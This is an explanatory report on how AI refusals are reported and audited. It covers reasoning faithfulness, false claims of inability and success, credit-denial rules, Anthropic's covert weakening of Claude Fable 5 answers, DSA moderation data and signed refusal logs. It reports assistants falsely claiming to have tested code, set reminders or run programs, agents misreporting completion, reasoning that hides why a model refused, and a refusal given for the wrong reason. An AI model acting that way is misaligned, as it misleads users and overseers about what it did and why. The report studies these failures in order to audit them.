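Both openings describe the same request, so a refusal that cited the illegality of identity theft would leave out what changed the decision. The researchers selected prompts on which the chain mattered most, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that reasoning can affect whether a model refuses without accurately explaining why. The reasoning summaries that commercial services show may also omit the relevant sentence.

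### Faithfulness in other tasks

Most research on faithful reasoning is also about ordinary answers, not refusals. A common method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, find the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) set out to compare open-weight reasoning models from several families. Its hypothesis was that models would be least faithful about hints in metadata and hints that exploit the grader.

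Published rates of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint disclosed it in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 test of 12 open-weight models, where faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. The two studies used different models and methods, so their figures are not evidence that faithfulness improved between 2025 and 2026.

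Faithfulness results can depend heavily on the test method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how results change with the classifier that judges the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the placement and form of a cue also affect the results. An auditor who tests refusal reasons should therefore publish the classifier's instructions along with the faithfulness rate.

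Training a model only for correct answers may make its stated reasons less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites 2026 experiments in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Training a model only to refuse the right requests might similarly do little to make it give the right reasons, although that would need to be tested separately.

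*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges a model's explanations by whether they help other models predict what it will do when the input changes and finds, more encouragingly, that they do. About 7% of explanations from frontier models led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for two small open models. Predictive value is a sensible standard for explanations of refusals too, because an integrator mainly wants to know what will happen after a change to the request. But refusals may be harder, since the paper also cites 2025 research that found models less faithful on ethical issues.

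### False claims of inability and success

A service that falsely claims to be unable to do something presents a policy decision as a technical problem. Such claims seem to be rare in response to openly harmful requests. In Li and colleagues' test, only 1% of non-compliant replies cited a lack of capacity, so at most 1% could have been false claims of inability. They may be more common when a model has to keep an integrator's instructions confidential. Integrators can also create them by accident, such as by copying the "unable to process" message in Anthropic's sample code.

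*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite mistake. The researchers examined Python-related conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistant's code is public, so they knew it could not browse the web, run programs or open files. In one conversation, the model refused a web-scraping request because scraping "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", when the relevant limit was its lack of internet access.

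This single example doesn't show how often models give the wrong reason, and O'Brien and colleagues did not run a counterfactual test. The missing internet access was a technical obstacle, but the model may have refused because its training led it to treat scraping as forbidden. In that case, its explanation would be faithful even though it was bad advice for the user.

The assistant more often failed to admit a limit at all. O'Brien and colleagues identified 450 conversations in which the user seemed to assume an ability the assistant lacked, and found an explicit refusal in only 138 of them (31%). The refusal rate was 63% for requests for images and other non-text output, 36% for running code and 25% for reading web pages. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed indirect admissions.

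Some of the other conversations were not deceptive: the model added a caveat or offered a script the user could run. In others, it claimed to have done things it could not have done. It told one user that it had tested code "against another website", and another that it had set a reminder for 2 pm. When a third user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389, it displayed the supposed output of a program, including two numbers not on the list.

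Users may learn less from a false success than from a visible failure. Of the users who asked the assistant to read web pages, 18% did so again in another conversation, while nobody repeated a request for an image. O'Brien and colleagues caution that people who saw an obvious failure may have stopped using the assistant.

Newer agents can run code and edit files, so a claim to have done so may be true, but agents still make false reports. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in more than a fifth of the episodes they studied in 2026. Those episodes came from developers' complaints, so the figure does not show how often agents misreport a task. It also includes inaccurate reports other than false claims of completion, and leaves out any the developer did not notice.

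An integrator can measure false completion by comparing the agent's report with independent records. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, the log should contain the command and its result. If an agent reports 500 tasks as done and a check of the files finds 40 unfinished, the false completion rate is 8%. The integrator should also check tasks that the agent reported as failed, because an agent that never reports success would have a false completion rate of zero.

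### Credit denial notices

US lenders had to give accurate reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that denies credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. According to the text quoted on BankersOnline, a lender cannot meet this requirement by citing its "internal standards or policies" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

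The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's stated reasons for denying credit to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. If the lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An AI service could follow the same rule by reporting the classifier's reason when a classifier blocked the request, and the model's reason when the model refused it.

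The commentary also bars a lender from giving "incomplete application" as the reason for a denial when it has enough information to decide, even if some information is missing. Giving that reason would be close to a false claim of inability.

Lenders can use a sample checklist, but ticking the nearest item does not satisfy the rule if that item is not the factor they used. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. That lender must give "insufficient bank references" as its reason, even though the sample form lists only credit references in general. It can add the reason to the form, or tick "other" and explain. Ticking "other" with an explanation is better than using a catch-all without one, because the applicant still learns the reason.

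ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) applies the rule to a bank that denied a mortgage because it could not determine whether the applicant's income would continue. The applicant earned enough at the time and was not a permanent resident. The bank could say that it was unable to determine the continuation or stability of income. It should not cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status", because neither was the actual reason.

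For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways to choose the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Bank references | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 20 | 8 |
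| Total | 47 | 80 | 33 |

Bank references are the main reason for the denial, but raising them to the average would give the applicant only 67 points, and the lender would still say no. So a genuine principal reason can fail a counterfactual test here too. The commentary deals with this by requiring lenders to disclose every principal reason, though it suggests that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason.

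The calculation is easy because this scoring system adds up points. A language model has no table of points, so a provider would need counterfactual tests or another method to estimate which features mattered. The CFPB addressed a similar difficulty in two circulars. In 2022, it said that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, in a circular covering AI and the sample checklist, it said that lenders could not rely on the listed reasons when these were inaccurate.

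CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes both circulars and dates their withdrawal to May 12, 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau as saying it should not enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance during its review. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to AI but left the rule in place. An unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked on August 24, 2026, still has the passage about the closest item on the form.

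The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, so they do not affect the duty to give accurate reasons. Advocacy groups are challenging the amendments in court, according to National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*.

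Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, Colorado banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant who corrects a wrong income figure and then gets the loan has in effect run a counterfactual test. If the bank still says no, the list of data alone won't show which other entry was responsible.

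## Holding a provider to account when it writes the reports

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it had decided to give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI models without telling the people who sent them. Deliberately worsening an answer without notifying the user is called silent degradation. Some customers would not have known there was a decision to dispute. The API would presumably have recorded each weakened answer as a normal completion, so even a careful count of refusals would have missed it.

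### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph on page 13 of its 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Willison (2026) reproduced the paragraph the next day. The paragraph concerned requests for work such as building pretraining pipelines (the software that runs a model's first and largest round of training), linking many computers to train one model, and designing chips for machine learning.

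The paragraph gave three examples of how Anthropic might limit the model: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its output in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains only a small number of weights. Fable 5 would not pass the request to another model, and the user would see no notice.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits would affect roughly 30% of those organisations' requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. Outsiders could not check either of Anthropic's estimates, because nothing marked the affected answers.

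The launch announcement disclosed less than the system card. In it, Anthropic listed three areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities). Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests in those areas, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. That promise was accurate for the three areas, but the announcement did not mention the fourth, so a customer who read only the announcement had no reason to suspect that Anthropic treated any request differently.

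Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others accepted the restriction, including the blogger thezvi, who in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considered it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using the model to develop their own frontier models.

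The objection to secrecy holds even if the restriction was justified. Ready (2026) explains the objection as an integrator in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. His small travel company trains its own software to rank search results. This is ordinary product work, but it uses techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. If Claude gave him bad advice about training a model, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

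The doubt also extends to answers that Anthropic did not weaken. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about quiet changes that worsened Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Once customers know that a provider sometimes weakens answers on purpose, they may suspect it of doing so whenever answers get worse. Researchers who test models have the same problem. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the secrecy would keep academics from benchmarking the model.

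Anthropic's own results show that a visible safeguard is easier to account for than a silent one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted, scored 88.0%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which plausibly explains most of the gap. Silent degradation could have produced a similar gap without a refusal count to explain it, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos 5 to compare the scores themselves.

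### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and why it stopped

Anthropic's defence, which Willison quotes, was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

This argument has some merit. Attackers can learn from each refusal they see, so a classifier that refuses visibly has to block many requests near the dangerous ones, including harmless ones. An attacker who gets no signal has to judge the quality of each answer instead, which is slow and uncertain.

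However, the people best able to make that judgement are the ones Anthropic most wanted to stop. A well-funded laboratory can run the suggested training code, measure its speed and compare it with code from other models, which a small company usually can't do. Anthropic had also announced that the safeguard existed, so a competent rival would know to look for it. The company did not apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It chose visible safeguards for those from the start, although attackers there also have strong motives to probe.

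The claim of "very few false positives" is also harder to test when the safeguard is invisible. Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find its errors without their complaints. *Understanding AI* describes a visible safeguard's mistake from the same week, when the question "What is protein?" caused Fable 5 to hand over to Opus 4.8. The author noticed at once and published the example. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

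Anthropic gave way within two days, apologising for making "the wrong tradeoff" and switching to a visible fallback, with the `frontier_llm` label as the reason on the API. In the full statement, reproduced in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. It told users they could contest a flag through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for API requests, none of which would have helped someone who never saw a flag.

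The company's stated reasons for the restriction also widened. The system card cites the company's terms of service and the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after the reversal, a spokesperson added national security and said the safeguards would prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. (The article describes the original policy as a switch to a less capable model, which the system card ruled out.) All of these reasons may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell from the statements which of them would have been enough on its own.

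Anthropic then rewrote the system card. The changelog entry for June 11 records that it replaced the description of the safeguard, and a later section still includes the phrase "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But the section on safeguards no longer contains the original paragraph, so readers who want the exact wording have to rely on copies like Willison's.

### Moderation reports under the Digital Services Act

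The reversal gave customers a label, but Anthropic still decides when to attach it. Social media companies have worked under a similar arrangement on a far larger scale since 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to send a copy to a public database that the European Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more. The database instead has an entry for each decision, which the platform must submit without undue delay.

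Each entry uses fixed fields, much like a refusal label with companion fields. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists the main ones: the type of content, whether the platform considered it illegal or only incompatible with its own rules, the extent to which software made the decision, and what the platform did, such as deleting a post or suspending an account.

The database leaves out the content for privacy reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the category label is therefore the main evidence of which kind of rule a platform enforced. A reader can see that a platform removed a video as hateful but can't watch the video. An auditor who has an AI provider's refusal counts but not the refused requests is in the same position.

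*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyses all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That was too many to check by hand, so the researchers looked for contradictions within the data, then compared it with the platforms' periodic transparency reports. They found inconsistencies throughout, most of all in the data from X, and concluded that self-reporting made the database's reliability doubtful.

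The clearest contradictions concern automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The same company wrote both accounts, and it may have used two definitions of "fully automated", or one account may have been wrong. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but a reader who relied on either account alone would have been misled about something.

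This method would work for AI services too. If a provider published its refusals by category, large customers could add up the refusals they received and check whether their totals were compatible with the provider's. If the provider reported 5,000 `bio` refusals for a month but three customers had received 7,000 between them, either the published figure would be wrong or the provider would be counting something different, such as users instead of requests.

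Vague labels are harder to expose because they contradict nothing. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* attributes the problem to the reporting tools as well as the companies, since a platform can comply formally while giving minimal detail. If a platform files both a spam link and a nude photograph under a general breach of its terms, both entries are true, but a researcher can't tell from either which rule the platform enforced. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* examines how well the database's broad categories match platforms' terms and conditions, because most entries record enforcement of those terms rather than the law. It summarises the earlier research as showing that the database makes data formally available without making moderation transparent in substance.

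A detailed form does not guarantee detailed answers. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines the database's 35-field form and 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Every published statement names the platform and gives its answer on whether the decision was automated. But part of the study's assessment of the form depended on a "no" in the field for whether the content was illegal, and only five of the 25 statements gave that answer. One statement per platform is too few to judge any company, and a language model did the initial coding, which the author then checked. The study also did not examine the statements platforms send to users, which may contain more than the public versions because the database has to exclude personal data.

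The European Commission has since tried to make the reports comparable, acknowledging that inconsistent reporting had made it hard to compare platforms. Its *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to start collecting data for uniform templates on July 1, 2025, with the first harmonised reports due at the beginning of 2026. Providers must now report how much content they removed, how many accounts they closed, how accurate their automated systems are and who does their moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that the templates come with binding instructions on structure and terminology.

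The Commission also planned to align the database's fields with the templates. This matters more than the uniform layout, because a platform that uses the same categories in the database and its reports can no longer blame contradictions on different definitions. But platforms still classify their own decisions, so the two sources will agree even if a company mislabels a political removal as spam in both.

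AI providers have no shared template. If they adopted one, the most useful part to copy would be the duty to report how accurate their automated systems are. Auditors could test a provider's published classifier error rates if it also stated how it defined an error and how large the sample was.

### Signed logs and the completeness rule

A template can't stop a provider from deleting an awkward entry later. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log that would make this much harder. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in June 2026. Kamimura was responding to a January 2026 incident in which, by his account, the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider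 claimed that its moderation was working. Nobody outside the company could check how many requests it had refused.

Under the proposal, the AI service creates a record called ATTEMPT as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check begins. This prevents a provider from logging only the requests that turn out to be harmless. The record contains an ID, the time, the name of the system and a hash of the prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text. It doesn't contain the text, but someone who suspects what the prompt was can hash their guess and see whether it matches.

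When the service finishes, it creates one of three outcome records: DENY if it refused the request, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if the system failed. Each outcome includes the ID of its attempt. The provider signs every record and registers it with the outside service, which adds it to a log that is meant only to grow and returns a receipt. Anyone who later checks a refusal verifies the signatures and receipts for both the attempt and the outcome, then confirms that the IDs match and that the outcome isn't dated earlier than the attempt.

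The core of the scheme is its completeness rule, which requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome:

number of ATTEMPT = number of DENY + number of GENERATE + number of ERROR

Suppose a log contains 10,000 attempts, 9,900 answers, 60 refusals and 30 errors. The outcomes add up to 9,990, so ten are missing. An auditor can identify the ten attempts by their IDs and ask the provider what happened to them. If they arrived a few seconds before the count, the service may still be working on them. If they are a week old, the provider either lost the outcomes or withheld them.

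The auditor can't rely on the totals alone and has to match each attempt with its outcome, which the draft also requires. If the provider had recorded ten answers twice, the outcomes would add up to 10,000 and hide the gap.

Other problems leave the log complete. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 0.03%, three of these 10,000 requests would get silently degraded answers, and each would have a GENERATE record because the service did produce content. The table shows how the rule handles this and other kinds of misreporting.

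| What happened | What the log contains | Does the rule expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withheld ten outcomes | Ten attempts without an outcome | Yes |
| It withheld ten outcomes and recorded ten others twice | Totals that balance | Only if the auditor matches the IDs |
| It recorded 20 refusals as errors | 40 refusals and 50 errors | No |
| It silently weakened three answers | Three ordinary GENERATE records | No |
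| It never logged 50 further requests | No trace of them | No |

Kamimura acknowledges that the scheme makes logged refusals auditable but doesn't prove that the service generated nothing outside the log. It also offers no protection if the provider and the outside service collude. The outside service doesn't enforce the completeness rule, so somebody has to run the check.

The draft does not define fallback, so two honest providers could produce logs that can't be compared. In the code-review assistant's example month, classifiers refused 4,000 requests, and a second model then answered 3,500 of them. A provider that logged one attempt per customer request would record 500 refusals, while one that logged an attempt for each model would record 4,000. Both logs would satisfy the rule. An answer that a classifier cuts off halfway is similarly hard to log, since it is partly a refusal and partly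 generated content.

The draft makes the reason for a refusal optional. It suggests 11 risk categories, which fit image generators best and include sexual imagery, deepfakes of real people and imitating an artist's style. It has none for hacking, biology or competing AI models, so the refused question about the memory bug would go under OTHER unless the provider added its own value. Kamimura mentions a possible official registry of categories but does not propose one yet.

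The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Version 03, from August 2026, mainly updates the references, leaves the records and the completeness rule unchanged, and expires on February 3, 2027. Its intended status is "informational", so even publication would not make it a standard. Internet-Drafts carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. A provider could still implement the scheme now, but "follows an IETF draft" would not mean that the IETF had approved it.

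### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers false labels, missing records and silent degradation together.

| Remedy | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside probes | Visible refusals that contradict a published policy | The tester rarely has an unrestricted version of the model for comparison |
| Customer-held receipts | Missing records and later changes to a label | A receipt does not show whether the answer was any good |
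| Inspection of provider records | Hidden interventions and false internal counts | The provider may control what the inspector sees |
| Whistleblowing | Practices that never reached a document | It depends on someone taking a personal risk |
| Penalties for false statements | Deterring deliberate lies | A vague or incomplete statement may not be false |

Probes cost little, but they do not easily detect silent degradation. When it affects 0.03% of traffic, an auditor sending random requests would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one affected request, and would then have to recognise it. A more promising approach is a targeted test, in which the auditor writes 200 programming problems in two versions, one about training a language model and one about something else, such as a weather simulation, with the same calculations in both. Suppose the model fails 30 problems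 only in the first version and 12 only in the second. A difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 such tests. That would justify an inspection, but not an accusation, because the model may simply find the language-model wording harder.

Receipts work best when the customer holds them. Kamimura's draft recommends that the provider store them, which leaves the evidence with the party under scrutiny. If the service sent the customer a receipt for each attempt and each outcome, a customer who got an answer without one would know that the log was incomplete. To prove it to others, the customer would also need a signed answer, because the provider could otherwise deny that the exchange took place. A receipt for an outcome would also prevent the provider from reporting a `cyber` refusal as a server error in its yearly figures.

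Inspection is the strongest remedy for silent degradation, because the provider's systems have to select which requests get weaker answers, and an inspector can look for that selection. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. An inspector who saw records of those failures could have learned of the safeguards even if the system card had left them out.

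The inspector would have to read requests within the 30-day retention period, because Anthropic deletes almost all Fable 5 traffic after that. Kamimura suggests that regulated services keep their signed logs for at least two years. For most of that time, the log would record that a request existed and what its outcome was, but nobody could read the request to judge whether the outcome was right. A provider could, with its customers' permission, set aside a random sample of requests for inspectors before deletion.

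Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 policy in one published paragraph, so no whistleblower was needed. Without that paragraph, an employee might have been the only realistic source. Penalties would also have achieved little here. The launch announcement omitted the fourth area, but the system card disclosed it the same day, so a company could argue that the two documents together were accurate. A penalty has to be based on a precise statement, such as "We mark every answer that we deliberately weaken", and few providers now promise anything so specific.

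The best combination is probably a precise public promise, receipts that customers hold and an inspector who can compare both with the provider's systems. The receipts limit what the provider can delete, and the inspector can look for interventions that never produce a distinct record.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select candidates. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The act specifies purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but does not list outcomes that the logs must distinguish.

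Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, already in force, to test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information is one of the grounds for a fine. These powers are the closest thing to a legal route for inspecting a provider's refusal records, though the Commission would need a reason to ask for them. Weakened answers about training pipelines would hardly count as a serious incident, a term that covers events such as deaths, serious damage to property and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

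California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. Fable 5's hidden limits were arguably such a restriction. If so, the paragraph in the system card may have helped Anthropic comply with the act, though it was also embarrassing. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It also protects employees who work on such risks when they report serious dangers or breaches of the act, but it might not protect an employee who objected only to weaker answers for competitors.

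New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but this notice does not cover the outcome of any single request.

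The rules on audits require less. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should involve outside evaluators in many cases, but these evaluators mainly assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards. California and New York do not require an outside audit of refusal records. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that one compliance framework covers both the California act and the EU code, and that the framework is about assessing and reducing systemic risk.

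None of these AI provisions prescribes refusal categories or requires a provider to tell a user when it has deliberately weakened an answer. The DSA does prescribe categories, but they cover platforms' decisions about content that users post. For now, a large customer is more likely to get such commitments through a contract, which could require the provider to label every refusal, mark every deliberately limited answer, give notice before changing a definition, and let an agreed auditor examine a sample of the records.
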